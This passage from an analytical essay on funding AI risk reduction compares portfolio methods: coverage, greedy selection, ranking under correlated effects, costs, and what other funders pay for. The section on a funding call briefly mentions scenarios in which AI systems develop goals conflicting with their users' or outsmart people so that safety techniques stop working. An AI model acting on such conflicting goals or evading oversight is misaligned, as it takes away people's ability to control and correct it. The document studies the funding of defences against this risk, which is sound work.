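| Fill the emptiest rows | Checks on power and research on gradual loss | 2.1 |
| Cover as many rows as possible | Monitoring and checks on power | 5.6 |
| Rank interventions by score and fund from the top | Monitoring and alignment training | 4.0–6.1 |
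| Choose the pair with the largest joint reduction | Usually monitoring and biosecurity | 5.5–6.0 |

The ranges arise because two interventions in the same row may work independently or may succeed in the same cases.

Filling the emptiest rows does worst by a wide margin, because it ignores the weights. Even perfect defences against power seizure and gradual loss would remove only 5 of the 20 points, fewer than monitoring and checks on power remove.

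### Covering as many rows as possible

Computer scientists know the second rule as the maximum coverage problem. Let $R_j$ be the set of rows with a tick in column $j$, and let $w_i$ be the weight of row $i$. With money for $k$ interventions, the planner looks for the set $S$ that solves

$$\max_{|S| \le k} \; \sum_{i \,\in\, \bigcup_{j \in S} R_j} w_i .$$

If every weight is 1, this is the number of rows with at least one tick. Monitoring covers two rows, and adding either checks on power or research on gradual loss brings the total to three. Weighting the rows by probability favours checks on power, because power seizure has a weight of 4 and gradual loss has a weight of 1.

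Anyone can compare all the pairs of five interventions by hand, but there are about $4 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose ten of the 831 mitigations in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. No known method finds the best set quickly in every case. The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which picks the column that covers the most weight, then repeatedly picks the column that adds the most weight not yet covered. Choosing ten of 831 this way takes fewer than 8,310 comparisons.

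Greedy choices can miss the best portfolio. Suppose there are six equally important rows. One column covers rows 2 to 5, another covers rows 1 to 3, and a third covers rows 4 to 6. A greedy planner who can fund two columns would take the four-row column first and end up covering five rows, although the other two columns together cover all six.

But the loss has a limit, and the proof is short. Let $\text{OPT}$ be the weight that the best $k$ columns cover, and $G$ the weight that the greedy planner has covered so far. The best $k$ columns together would add at least $\text{OPT} - G$, so at least one of them would add $(\text{OPT} - G)/k$ or more. The greedy pick adds at least as much as that one. Each pick therefore cuts the shortfall to at most $1 - 1/k$ of what it was, and after $k$ picks

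$$\text{greedy} \;\ge\; \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] \text{OPT} \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\text{OPT} \approx 0.63 \,\text{OPT}.$$

For two interventions, the guarantee is 75%. It falls towards 63% as $k$ grows.

The proof assumes that all interventions cost the same, that adding one never makes things worse, and that an intervention never adds more to a larger portfolio than it would to a smaller one. The guarantee is also relative to the best set in the same table, so if the ticks are wrong, a greedy set that reaches 63% of the optimum may be worth very little.

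A more basic flaw of coverage as a goal is that one tick is enough to count a row as finished. Once monitoring has a tick against takeover, alignment training would add nothing to coverage, although 7 of the row's 10 points remain. Monitoring and checks on power are still a good choice in the example, but only because monitoring happens to address the two rows with the most weight.

### Why ranking fails

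The most natural rule for a funder is probably to rank applications by score and fund them in order until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that ranking generally fails to get the most risk reduction for the money when the reductions are uncertain and correlated. This is because an intervention's value then depends on what else the funder supports, and no score for a single intervention can include that.

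In the example, alignment training and monitoring have the two highest scores. If they succeed or fail independently, together they remove 5.1 points of takeover risk, and monitoring also removes 1 point of pandemic risk, for a total of 6.1. If they succeed in the same cases, the total is 4.0, the same as monitoring alone.

Monitoring and biosecurity also overlap, but only on the pandemic. If they work independently, together they remove 3.0 points from the pandemic, and monitoring removes another 3.0 from takeover, for a total of 6.0. If they overlap fully on the pandemic, the total is still 5.5.

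A simple way to use this is to rank again after each choice. Monitoring comes first, and the planner then asks what each remaining intervention would add to it:

| Second intervention | Points added if independent of monitoring | Points added with full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 2.1 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Checks on concentrated power | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Research on gradual loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |

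Alignment training is the best second choice only if it is almost completely independent of monitoring, and even then it leads by just 0.1 points. The planner might think there is some chance that both overlapping pairs are independent, and otherwise expect full overlap in both. In that case, the best second choice on average is alignment training if the chance of independence is above about 94%, biosecurity if it is between 20% and 94%, and checks on power if it is below 20%. Few people could say whether the chance is 50% or 70%, but biosecurity is the best second choice either way.

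Correlation can matter even if the benefits simply add up. For example, a planner might be choosing two of three research projects, each of which would save 100 lives if its main idea were right. The first two rely on the same idea, which has a 50% chance of being right, and the third relies on a separate idea with a 45% chance. Ranking the projects individually would favour the first two, which together save 100 lives on average but have a 50% chance of saving nobody. The first and third save 95 on average, with only a 27.5% chance of saving nobody. Cox states the goal as maximising expected utility, which can allow for a planner who would accept saving slightly fewer lives on average to make total failure less likely.

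According to Cox, the scoring systems used for terrorism, environmental hazards, computer vulnerabilities and business risks all ignore these correlations. He recommends the methods investors use to choose a portfolio. His earlier article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), found little rigorous research on whether tables of frequency and severity ratings improve decisions.

A portfolio method needs more estimates than a ranking does, but the planner has to estimate overlap only for pairs of interventions that share a row. Twenty interventions make 190 pairs, too many to estimate well, but most of them won't share a row. In the example, only two of the ten pairs do. Ranking works well for interventions that act on different routes, provided the planner only wants the largest average reduction. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell,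 2015) similarly recommends a simple quantitative model that managers then review.

### Costs and other funders

So far, all the interventions have cost the same. If monitoring cost twice as much as each of the others, the budget would buy either monitoring alone, which removes 4.0 points, or alignment training and biosecurity, which together remove 5.5. Ranking interventions by points removed per dollar takes these differences into account, but it can lead to poor choices when some projects would use much of the budget. Suppose the budget is $10 million, and the planner can choose between a $1 million project that removes 0.2 points and a $10 million programme that removes 1 point. The small project removes twice as much per dollar, but funding it first leaves too little money for the programme. It therefore helps to compare the final list with the best single project the budget could buy.

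Some funders use a fixed bar instead of a ranked list. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, requires each dollar of its global health and wellbeing grants to produce a thousand dollars' worth of benefit by its own measure, according to a post quoted in *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026). A bar lets staff decide on one grant without waiting for the others. But it has the same weakness as ranking, because two overlapping grants could each clear the bar even when the second adds almost nothing to the first.

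Diminishing returns are a reason to split the money further. Suppose half a grant buys two-thirds of an intervention's effect. Four half-grants, for monitoring, alignment training, biosecurity and checks on power, would remove 6.8 points if everything were independent, more than any pair of full grants. With full overlap, they would remove only 4.7. The two-thirds figure is also optimistic for some kinds of work. For example, half the money needed for a laboratory may not be enough to build a usable one.

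The planner also needs to know what other people will pay for. If another funder is going to pay for biosecurity in any case, a grant for it may add nothing, and monitoring is worth less too, because there is less pandemic risk left to remove. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) is a useful starting point. It estimates spending and staff for eleven funders, and these are five of them:

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 | Staff | Focus |
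|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | Broad; finds most grants through its own research |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 8 | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between advanced AI systems |
| SFF | $30 million | 8 | Mostly existential risk from AI; its funder's priorities include restrictions on AI |
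| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | 2 | Academic research |

The *AI safety funder bulletin* calls many of its figures best guesses, and some money appears in two rows because one funder gives through another. Still, Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Macroscopic's priorities also include AI welfare and the interaction of AI systems, two of the least-covered rows in the table of federal documents. A funder who wants to fill those gaps should talk to Macroscopic first.

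Other funders' money may disappear all at once. Stan (September 2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that about $40 billion a year in future giving depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed at $1.5 trillion, but many of its employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that the established funders Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have a lot of money in AI. If so, a planner who leaves a row to other funders could find that three of them stop paying in the same month. One of the people Chen consulted thought this might be tolerable, since safety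 funding could be worth much less if AI had stalled.

### People, time and side effects

A grant also needs people to do the work. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes staff time as the main limit on the funder's own growth, and reports more promising projects in the field than people to work on them. Money for a thin row could therefore draw researchers from a crowded one, which may be fine, or from another thin one. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorts the projects of four training programmes by theme to see where new researchers are coming from. This kind of count still measures attention, but it gives some idea of who will be available to hire in a year or two.

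Lead time also reduces an intervention's value. If the 10% risk of takeover is spread evenly over ten years and alignment training takes three years to start working, it misses three-tenths of the risk and is worth 2.1 points instead of 3.0. If most of the risk falls in the first three years, it loses most of its value. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years, while its other AI teams are organised by theme and hedge across different timelines. It also argues that money now is worth more to an organisation than money in two years, because hiring and planning take time whatever the budget.

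Some interventions change each other's value. In the earlier example, alignment training raised the risk of a power seizure from 4% to 5% and had a net value of 2 points. Checks on power remove 40% of that risk, so they are worth 2.0 points alongside alignment training and 1.6 without it. Together, the two interventions remove 4.0 points of risk, more than the 3.6 you get by adding their separate scores.

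A greedy planner handles such pairs badly. In an extreme case, monitoring and a law requiring companies to report its findings might each be useless without the other. Each would score zero alone, so the planner would never pick either one first. The easiest remedy is to add a column for the two together, at their combined cost.

### Ratings of research areas

Researchers have published several attempts to say what deserves support. The older ones score interventions one at a time. In 2020, Critch, an AI researcher, rated ten research areas out of 10, in what he described as "entirely subjective" scores. Helpfulness means how much contributions to the area would help prevent a catastrophe comparable to human extinction. Neglect means how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks people need, regardless of how fashionable the area is. He also forecast neglect for 2030:

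| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how rational agents reason) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
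| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness in new situations | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The forecasts are the most unusual part, and they matter for slow projects. A planner who multiplied helpfulness by neglect would rank interpretability second using the 2020 scores but joint fifth using the 2030 ones. Critch didn't multiply the scores himself, and they are too rough for much arithmetic.

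Critch's low score for robustness is surprising given that the Shallow Review lists 29 agendas for a closely related problem. He thought companies would work on robustness anyway because they need it to sell products, and that progress would mostly help them deploy AI faster. His helpfulness scores deliberately account for people using the research for other purposes, which a tick for "addresses takeover" does not. He also thought that getting one AI system to do what one person wants was inadequate for a world with many people and many AI systems, so he favoured areas such as accountability. But his table gives each area a single score for preventing catastrophe, so a planner can't tell which route accountability's score of 8 applies to.

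Hendrycks and a co-author later rated open problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, using dots instead of numbers. Research on honesty, power aversion and moral decision-making in AI systems got the same ratings in all three areas: three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. Automated moral philosophy differed only in getting one dot for tractability. A funder with money for two of the first three areas could not use the dots to choose among them.

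The text around the dots is more useful. Each entry includes criticisms and an estimate of how much the research might also make AI more capable, a drawback that most tables omit. For power aversion, Hendrycks and his co-author question whether any military would want it without international coordination. They also expected honesty to become less neglected soon, so a planner should check its neglectedness rating before using it.

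### What funders publish

Coefficient Giving has published more detail than most. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical research in 21 areas. A star marks an area that the funder was especially eager to support, and a dagger marks one with a high bar:

| Cluster | Areas | Stars | Daggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
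| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

These are columns, and the nearest things to rows are two scenarios that explain the choice of areas. In one, AI systems of roughly human ability develop goals that conflict with their users' goals. In the other, the systems become far more capable than people, and today's safety techniques stop working. Both belong in the takeover row of the invented matrix. According to the call, staff might ask applicants to connect their proposals to these scenarios, in which case the applicants would in effect fill in the cells.

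There are no probabilities for the scenarios and no budget for each area. The stars are rough weights, but for interventions rather than scenarios. Coefficient Giving cautions that the areas reflect what its evaluators know well and aren't a list of the most important ones. Choosing areas this way is sensible when spending $40 million, because evaluators are likely to make better grants in fields they understand, but it doesn't show that an unlisted field is unimportant.

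The call does discuss common-cause failure, though only in prose. It says that most techniques that might help with early systems rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. One of the two "alternative" areas covers entirely new approaches to superintelligence, in case none of the current ones is enough. This looks like a hedge that a portfolio method would favour, but the call marks it with a dagger. There may be a good reason, such as the difficulty of telling a promising new approach from a hopeless one, but the call doesn't give it.

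Other calls cover other routes. In a call on engineered biological threats, Coefficient Giving (2026) mentions that AI could make it easier for bad actors to develop weapons. The funder also has a separate call for research on AI governance. Its spending on biosecurity grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, while its spending on technical AI safety, security and training grew from $168 million to $351 million. In both years, the second amount was between five and six times the first. The amounts depend partly on costs, staff and the proposals that arrive, so the ratio doesn't show that the funder considers takeover five times as important as a pandemic.

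The funder's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) seeks people to start organisations around problems "that no one owns", which is close to filling empty rows. Staff may well compare these grants in private. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page about placements for trainee researchers, mentions write-ups of possible projects' importance, neglectedness and tractability, including interviews with outside experts.

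The Shallow Review's *Methodology* page lists more than a dozen other maps of the field. One is the Alignment Project, a grant programme from the UK AI Security Institute that sorts alignment research largely by discipline, which helps a mathematician or an economist find a suitable topic. Two others are the Peregrine Report, which collects experts' proposals for reducing AI risk, and the Singapore Consensus, which sets out research priorities. A planner could take columns from all three, but would probably have to work out the routes, weights and overlaps separately.

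No funder seems to publish a full coverage matrix that lists the routes in rows, weights them and records which interventions overlap. Funders have understandable reasons not to, since applicants would quickly learn to describe every project as a defence against the route with the most weight, and a frank list of gaps in biosecurity could help an attacker. But without such a table, outsiders can't tell whether a route gets few interventions because it is unlikely, because there are too few good proposals or because funders overlooked it.

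### Should each funder cover every route?

Small funders have good reason to specialise. Judging a proposal on DNA screening takes different knowledge from judging one on constitutional law, and seven of the eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* have the equivalent of only one or two full-time staff. Some offers are also narrow by design. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download, and it would be unreasonable to expect such a programme to cover pandemics and coups.

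Specialising also avoids duplication. Suppose two funders have the same matrix, each can afford one intervention, and monitoring can use only one grant. If both follow the ranking, they both fund monitoring and together remove 4.0 points. If one agrees to fund biosecurity instead, they remove 5.5 to 6.0 points.

Each specialist funder may assume that someone else is covering the remaining rows. None of the short descriptions in the *AI safety funder bulletin* mentions seizure of power by a small group. Macroscopic's work on misuse might include it, and so might the veto committees and off-switches that interest Tallinn, who funds SFF. Some funders are also badly placed to fund work on certain rows. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would be an odd choice as the main funder of limits on what AI companies can do.

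The largest funder has 70 staff and over half the money, so it makes sense for it to check every row while the others specialise and tell one another what they have declined to fund. This would work better than requiring every funder to cover every route, because they would then probably all pick the best-known project in each row. A good proposal on power seizure that three funders have turned down as outside their remit is much better evidence of a gap than an empty cell.
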